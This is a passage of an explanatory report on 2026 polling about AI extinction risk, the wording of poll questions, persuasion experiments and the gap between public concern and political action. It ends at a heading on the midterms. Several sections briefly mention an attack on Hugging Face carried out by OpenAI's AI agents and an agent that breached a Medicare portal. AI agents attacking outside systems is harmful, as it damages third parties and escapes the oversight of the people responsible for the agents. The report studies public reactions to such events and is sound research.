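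The week after Coxon's thread, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. The sample size comes from a Korean report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

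The lowest figure comes from a poll for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a CBS News and YouGov poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though not necessarily by causing extinction (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

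Other pollsters, including YouGov, which had asked in July for *The Economist*, asked about the speed of AI development. Reuters and Ipsos did too, and their results appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll on the subject by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked about risk in general. The researchers collected the answers in October 2025 and published them in June 2026.

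| Poll | Dates | American sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | How risky AI will be for society | 48.6% chose the top two of five levels |
| *The Argument* (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| *The Economist* and YouGov | July 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% too quickly, 24% about right, 2% too slowly |
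| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | The same | Whether to pause or continue development | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | Adults | What should happen to AI development | Most want it slower, but not stopped |
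| Reuters and Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | The same | What AI companies should do about pace | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep going, 5% speed up |
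| Associated Press and NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Associated Press published its poll on 8 October, ten days after the last interviews. All of these polls therefore predate METR's report on Anthropic and the frightened statements of November, so they can't show whether those changed anyone's mind.

### "Concerned", "moderate risk" and "likely"

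People are often concerned about things they think are unlikely. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of wiping out humanity could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely.

The three headline figures could all come from the same set of opinions. Suppose people say they are concerned if they put the probability of extinction above 1%, see at least a moderate risk above 5%, and call extinction likely above 50%. Suppose also that 27% of people are above 50%, 36% are between 5% and 50%, 10% are between 1% and 5%, and 27% are below 1%. Then 73% would say they are concerned, 63% would see at least a moderate risk, and 27% would call extinction likely, which matches the headline figures. These thresholds are invented. Nobody knows which ones people use, and "moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

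The questions also didn't specify a time frame. A person who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2500 would give Politico the same answer as Coxon, who feared it could happen by 2030. So even an answer of "almost certain" is no evidence that the respondent accepts premise 4, that this could happen soon.

The totals also don't show what people think would cause the disaster. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Coxon was mainly warning about systems that escape human control. Many of the 73% may be thinking first of a terrorist or a government with a powerful new weapon, a fear that doesn't depend on premises 2 and 3.

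The Wisconsin figures suggest that people often have something milder than extinction in mind when they call AI risky. Of the respondents, 48.6% thought AI would be very risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and only 24.1% for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondent along with everyone else, so anyone thinking of it should rate the personal risk about as high as the risk to society.

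Headline writers blur these distinctions further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* overstates the Politico poll, in which people rated a risk but did not say whether they were afraid. Jain's headline understates the result by saying voters think AI "could" end humanity, when they had called this likely.

### Pause, slow down or stop

Politico asked people whether AI development should pause to reduce the risks, because AI was "good enough", or continue, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In response, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continuing, while most of the rest didn't know.

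Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the full results, in which 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanted to slow down. Such a stop is a kind of pause, but it had far less support than Politico's pause. The most likely explanation is that many people who prefer a pause to carrying on would rather slow down if that option is offered. CBS News also found that most Americans wanted slower development but not a stop.

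Fewer people give an opinion when it is easy to avoid giving one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing down would be good and 13% that it would be bad, so about a third were unsure or didn't answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 4% didn't choose one of the four options. Quinnipiac uses interviewers, and it is easier to tick "not sure" on a screen than to say it to a stranger.

The largest majorities come from questions in which one option is hard to defend. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 voters told Fox News they preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep America ahead of countries like China. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to get AI right, even if that slowed progress, rather than rush and risk mistakes.

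Campaigners also commission polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, found that nearly three-quarters of 2,000 adults supported slow and heavily regulated development. The institute had an interest in the result because it had called for the six-month halt in 2023. But the figure is no higher than those from Fox News and Axios Harris (the Daily Beast's source), neither of which had such a campaign to promote.

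A clear majority of Americans would like AI companies to go more slowly, but no majority chose a pause or a stop in any of the American polls in the table.

### Answers without a prompt

To avoid suggesting the answer, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI, but not people who mention only "technology".

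Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

| Wave | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% |

If each wave was a random sample of 300, the latest figure would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the increase since December 2025 would be between 3 and 17 points. So awareness has probably risen, but it is much less certain that the rise is accelerating.

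The participants came from the survey platform Prolific, so they probably spend more time online than other Americans and may have heard more about AI. The 34% figure therefore may not hold for the US public as a whole. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take every question seriously, and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 wave, had the same doubts and thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

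An open-ended question shows what comes to mind more than what people believe. Respondents have to name three events even if they think all of them are very unlikely, and someone who lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid may still give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone. A prompted question records what people think of the claim itself, but some may never have considered it until the pollster brought it up.

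The gap used to be much wider. Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inelligenciától* (2023) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in August 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and the question closely followed the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the Observatory's waves before and after that poll, only 12% and 15% of participants thought of AI unprompted, so most of the people who agreed in 2023 had probably not been worrying about extinction from AI before they were asked.

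### What changed after the warnings

When pollsters asked Americans directly about AI, their answers hardly changed in September. YouGov found in July that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the Associated Press found 64% in late September. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

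Public opinion of AI had already become more negative before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. The share who thought government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

The Pew Research Center has a longer series on whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 50% in 2025. Pew's question covers every kind of concern, not just concern about extinction.

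Some people may have become more worried in September without changing their answers. A person who already thought in July that AI was advancing too quickly could not tell the next pollster that they now believed it more strongly. Greater worry among such people would fit with the rise in the Observatory's figure, though its latest wave may also reflect the Hugging Face attack and other summer events.

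### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Distrust was already high in 2023, when Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 82% of voters didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. In May 2026, large majorities thought the companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

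Although most people distrusted AI leaders, about half of Politico's respondents thought that those who warn the technology could kill humanity really believe it. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

These opinions are compatible, because someone can think that an executive is truly frightened of AI and will build it anyway. Coxon accused his former employers of roughly this.

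Americans don't have much confidence in politicians to handle AI. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reported that 39% trusted neither party on the issue, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Party, age and sex

In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought that outcome almost certain. The two groups differed more over what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly split, at 44% to 40%.

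These partisan gaps are small by American standards. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the relative lack of polarisation striking, given that almost every other issue divides the parties. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 48.7% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very risky for society.

That may be changing. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told the Associated Press that it was developing too fast. The gap grew from 12 points to 22, although the national figure was almost the same. Between the two polls, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, which may have influenced his supporters. But the polls came from different organisations, and results for one party are less precise than national ones, so part of the change could be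 a result of how the polls were done.

Younger people are more worried than older ones in some polls and less worried in others. In the Associated Press poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. The Wisconsin researchers found that 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those over 65. But in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slow and careful development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Older people may simply like the idea of taking care, while younger people may have more to fear from the speed of change because they have more of their careers ahead of them.

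Women are somewhat more worried than men. In Wisconsin's survey, 51% of women and 45.1% of men considered AI very risky for society. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) found that men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries he examined. He suggested that women suffer more from deepfakes and online harassment.

### Other countries

Public First also put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 adults in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in every country, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An average of 12% across the six countries thought it almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the average in the other five was about 11%.

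Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Magyar Nemzet's *ennyien rettegnek attól, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia elpusztítja az emberiséget* (2026) reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind if that made AI safe. Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026) notes that party loyalty mattered less in Europe and Canada than in the United States.

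Dessewffy reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. When asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

People outside the West are often more positive about AI. In a 25-country Pew survey from 2025, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Gallup found that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can like AI and still fear what it may become, so Gallup's result is compatible with Politico's. But it is a good reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American opinion.

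### Whether people mean what they say

Political scientists have long known that people will give opinions they don't have. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked them whether they had an opinion.

Several results suggest that some answers about extinction are like this. Many people agreed with the warning in 2023, though few would have thought of it themselves, and the number of undecided people varies greatly with how easy a poll makes it to say so. Jain found that nearly all the voters who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their two most important issues, though they may have thought extinction was distant or impossible to prevent.

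Careless clicking is a problem in online polls too, but it can't easily account for the 17% in Politico's poll who thought extinction almost certain. Pew once asked people on websites that pay for survey answers whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. If one person in eight had chosen at random among six answers, each answer would have gained only about two points.

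Chilson, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects instead that fear is running ahead of experience. Magyar Nemzet supports this with a finding from the six-country poll that a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used AI. But experience with chatbots is much less useful for judging what a superintelligence would do than for judging whether a chatbot can write a letter. Hubinger and Coxon have also used AI a great deal.

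The evidence fits a fairly small group of people who are convinced and a much larger group who accept the possibility when someone mentions it. The convinced group is probably between a sixth and a third of Americans, based on figures of 17% from Politico, 27% from *The Argument* and 34% from the Observatory. Nobody has checked whether the same people would give all three answers.

National poll totals can stay steady while individuals change their answers, so steady totals don't show whether people have settled beliefs. In 1964 Philip Converse published an analysis of surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues the totals barely changed, but so many individuals switched sides that their answers looked random. If 63% of people see at least a moderate risk from AI in two successive polls, and everyone answers at random each time, only 63%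 of those who said so the first time will say so again, compared with nearly 100% if everyone has settled beliefs.

A better poll would therefore interview the same people again after several months. Pollsters would first ask whether people had thought about the subject, then ask for a percentage and a date instead of a word like "moderate". Half the sample could hear the claim reversed, such as that people will always be able to control AI, since someone who would agree with both versions doesn't hold either belief. Pollsters could also ask for the chance of extinction within 10 years and within 100. Anyone who gives a higher number for 10 years than for 100 is guessing. Presenting counterarguments would show how easily people give up their answers. Pew and NORC could each run such a poll, because both repeatedly interview large panels of the same people.

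## Whether arguments and wording change minds

To learn whether an argument changed people's minds, researchers have to ask them the same question before and after they hear the argument, and also ask a second group who never hear it. An ordinary poll can't show this, and much of the research on warnings about AI skips one of these steps.

### A book event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

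Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who responded both times. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them.

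The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the effect, because the median could only move by a whole range. The mean, which they calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

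People who said they had known little about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

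Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all nine changes would be increases only once in 512 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he was obviously hoping for, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and started from a median of 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and the result would look too favourable if sceptics were more likely to skip the second.

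Kestin and Soares asked people how familiar they were with the subject only after the event, so anyone surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand. That alone could produce some of the difference between newcomers and experts. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, which is a little worrying after a single evening with one speaker.

### Arguments with and without a reply

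The research project AI Impacts ran a less formal survey in 2024 and found much smaller changes. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

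In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who became less worried said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop, so they removed them. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3%.

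The effect is very small and may not be real. If the arguments did nothing and people moved up or down at random, a gap between 20% and 15% would appear in a sample of 500 about 6 or 7 times in 100. The fall in the first round is harder to explain by chance, even though only 40 people took part. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds and didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in some other way.

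If counterarguments do have this effect, a warning will be less persuasive in public than in an experiment where people hear only one side. Huang, Marcus and Trump all replied to Coxon within a week.

The answer format also affected the results. People typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave lower estimates from the start. Young suggests that the buttons for "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

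One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The survey presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third for how compelling people found it and third from last for raising their estimates. So how compelling people find a message is a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs.

Arguments about people misusing or mishandling AI raised participants' risk estimates more than arguments about AI as a new kind of being. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) had set out one of the more effective arguments, that people who broadly agree about what is good today might choose futures that others would find catastrophic if AI gave them far more power. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of experts' risk estimates, while participants' own estimates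 averaged 24%, and a commenter on the report suggested that the expert figure lowered them. These rankings are all uncertain because there were only about 45 people per argument.

A pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, seems to show much larger effects. He had 100 people read short explanations of AI's catastrophic risks, for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% were more supportive of federal regulation by their own account. According to *Effective AI Outreach*, one article used Cotra's comparison of humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company, and 52% of those who read it became moderately or much more concerned.

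The difference in method probably explains much of the gap between 79% and 20%. Wilson's participants described how they had changed, and it is polite and easy to say that an article has affected you. Grace and Young instead compared two estimates.

### What people choose when they compare messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

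The study used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times with different sets. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and zero if they pick it equally often as each. On average, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

When people compared messages on a screen, they preferred those about jobs most, then those about children, and those about existential risk least. The researchers did not measure whether the messages made anyone more worried or led anyone to act. A message about existential risk could come last even if it were nearly as effective as the others, for example if it would lead 10% of readers to sign a petition and each of the others would lead 11% to sign. People also found the decoy about music compelling, though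 it did little to change their estimates, which is another reason for caution.

Existential risk did worst or second worst in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results were less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests when it says the theme did worst "across all demographics". Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One badly received sentence about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Weapons of mass destruction, a theme hardly less frightening than extinction, did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

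Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. Their paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children, then directing the resulting pressure towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Its own focus groups raise a doubt about this strategy, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

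The ranking may also differ elsewhere. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), based on research in Britain in the first quarter of the year, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried people more than unemployment did. Teneo is a consultancy that sells communication advice, so it has a reason to say that companies have misjudged the public.

According to Safe to Say, a website that advises on how to talk about AI rules, the Future of Life Institute set pro-safety statements against pro-innovation ones in a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters. The pro-safety statements won by between five to one and seven to one on every question. Like the rankings of the 18 messages, these results show which statements people already preferred, but not that reading them changed anyone's mind.

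### Chief executives and a real attack

In 2026 Engagious, an American research company, played scripts about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name the client who commissioned it or give the number of participants. It recommends a "compelling narrative" in favour of safety rules, so the client probably wanted such rules.

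In the first round, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, an emergency "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these measures. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

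This fits with *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey answers, which found that support for legal rules was closely linked to whether people thought existing EU regulation was adequate. The analysis is observational, so it can't show that doubts about existing rules cause support for new ones. People who want stricter rules for some other reason will also tend to call the present ones inadequate.

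The first script also tried to make catastrophe seem plausible by quoting warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

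The result doesn't prove that the attack made the difference. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, dropping a claim that AI makes people stupider, which had tested badly, and adding a remark that the risks sound like something from Hollywood. News about AI also changed between the rounds. Without published scores or a group that heard the old script in August, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change mattered.

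### Other messengers and more hopeful messages

The executives' warnings failed with conservatives, which suggests that people judge a warning partly by who gives it. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaigner who recruits parents and religious leaders to support AI safety, told Shapira that even trillions of dollars probably wouldn't change public opinion much if the message came from big technology companies. This is plausible because few Americans trust those companies, but his experience comes from campaigns, not controlled tests.

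In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, the economist Brodeur and his colleagues varied who delivered the message. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. But most people have no reason to think that either would lie about AI and electricity. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to a warning from someone who gave up shares in the company he is criticising, or from an executive who is still selling the product.

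*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Campaigners who warn about extinction can't honestly copy this method, because researchers don't agree about the danger. They could truthfully say that about 38% to 51% of the AI researchers in a large 2023 survey, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. This may not work as well, given how badly the appeal to experts did in Grace and Young's survey.

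Messages in favour of AI have mostly done poorly too. Teneo tested several on 2,004 British adults, and only one had a measurable effect. It raised support for AI from 45% to 56%, far more than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size. But when a company tests several messages and highlights the most successful, the result tends to overstate how well that message would do in a second test. Engagious also played its participants an optimistic script. They didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

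Frightening messages have worked slightly better, but their effects are small, as were those of the headlines about existential risk in Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments.

Even people who agree that a danger is real argue about how to describe it. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on the Hugging Face attack, Patel called the groups of AI agents on the message board "civilizations". Critics said this made software sound like people and distracted from OpenAI's poor security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepted that OpenAI should be held responsible for its agents, but argued that the metaphor helped people without technical training understand why the attack was alarming. Researchers could test this by describing the attack to one group with the metaphor and to another without it, then asking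 both groups what happened and who was responsible.

### Why concern was high in September

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. Ten months later, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and news outlets were covering the subject widely.

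These facts conflict much less than they seem to. People can be concerned about extinction and still find a message about their children's safety more compelling. Concern was also high before September 2026, as Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people worried about losing control of AI. Answers to most of the repeated poll questions about AI barely changed that month. The clearest changes, and so the ones that need explaining, were in how many people thought of extinction unprompted and how much they talked about it.

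Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) names three causes: the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the high probabilities of disaster that other insiders gave. All three happened within about two months, so polls can't separate their effects.

Coxon and Hubinger may have succeeded where executives had failed because they seemed to gain less from speaking. But other people with similar credentials had resigned and warned the public before, and few listened. The Hugging Face attack can't fully explain their success either, because a month after it happened, most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of it. They were alarmed once they heard about it, so people may have needed both the attack and someone to tell them about it. Rakesh Shah of the cybersecurity company Quest Software told the Wall Street Journal that the resignation and the attack had together changed his conversations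 with customers.

Repetition may have made people more receptive to warnings about AI. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the creators' videos didn't mention the worst forecasts. In March the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk, which had less effect than he expected. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that in September friends and relatives began calling him to ask how worried they should be. His film might have contributed to their worry, or they might have seen the news and remembered that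 he had studied the subject.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would use the same warning throughout and randomly vary three things:

- **Messenger:** a serving chief executive, or a researcher who resigned.
- **Event:** a true account of an attack by AI agents, or an equally long description of a danger that hasn't happened.
- **Repetition:** one reading, or four over two weeks.

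A control group would read about something unrelated, and another group would read a warning about jobs. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could use real statements in which an executive and a former employee make nearly the same point. Because the Hugging Face case is now famous, they would need a less familiar one, such as the agent that breached a Medicare portal, and would first ask participants whether they had heard of it.

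Before reading anything, all participants would estimate the probability of extinction within ten years. They would estimate it again after reading, and again a month later. They would also list the most important problems facing the country and receive a link to a real petition. Half the participants would read a sceptic's reply before the final survey, because people usually hear one in ordinary life.

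| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Messenger | The former employee's warning raises estimates more than the executive's, with or without a real attack |
| Event | The account of the attack raises estimates more than the imagined danger, whoever gives the warning |
| Repetition | Four readings raise estimates more than one, and the difference is still there a month later |
| Different outcome measures | The extinction warning raises estimates most, but the warning about jobs produces more signatures |

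More than one of these results could occur. The attack might also make an executive more believable without changing how believable a former employee is, because the former employee was believable already. Detecting that the attack's effect depends on the messenger takes many more people than comparing two messengers. If estimates have a standard deviation of 28 points, a study would need about 1,400 people per messenger to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two messengers. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point change in that difference due to the attack, it would need about 11,000 people in total, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

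The cost would be manageable. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for similar experiments by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people. At that price, recruiting 11,000 people would cost about $90,000, though asking them to come back several times would cost more. The organisation has since run a randomised trial, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Willingness to act is closer to what campaigners need to know than a ranking of messages, but people who say they are willing to sign a petition don't always sign one.

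## Why concern seldom becomes action

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few have marched about it or given up chatbots, and most voters put other issues first. How wide this gap looks depends partly on the poll question, because people can call ten problems urgent but can name only one as the most important.

### Where AI ranks

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and *Most Important Problem* lists the results by month. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC counted every issue that people considered among the most important to their vote, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).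 Fox News asked only how urgent it was for the federal government to deal with AI regulation, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the answers.

| Poll | Date | Question | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | To October 2026 | Most important problem, in people's own words | 1% | Government, 26% |
| Pew | July 2026 | One issue for candidates to discuss, in people's own words | Below 4% | Economy, 29% |
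| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Urgency of federal action on AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent | Question about AI only |

Gallup has no separate category for AI, so the 1% is for "advancement of computers/technology". It was the same in August, September and October, so Coxon's thread made no visible difference. But Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people a month and rounds to whole numbers, so a rise from 0.6% to 1.4% would not show.

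The economy still comes out well ahead when people can give more answers. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults listed up to five problems they wanted the government to work on, and about 7 in 10 included at least one economic issue. AI also ranks low outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

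### The November 2026 midterms

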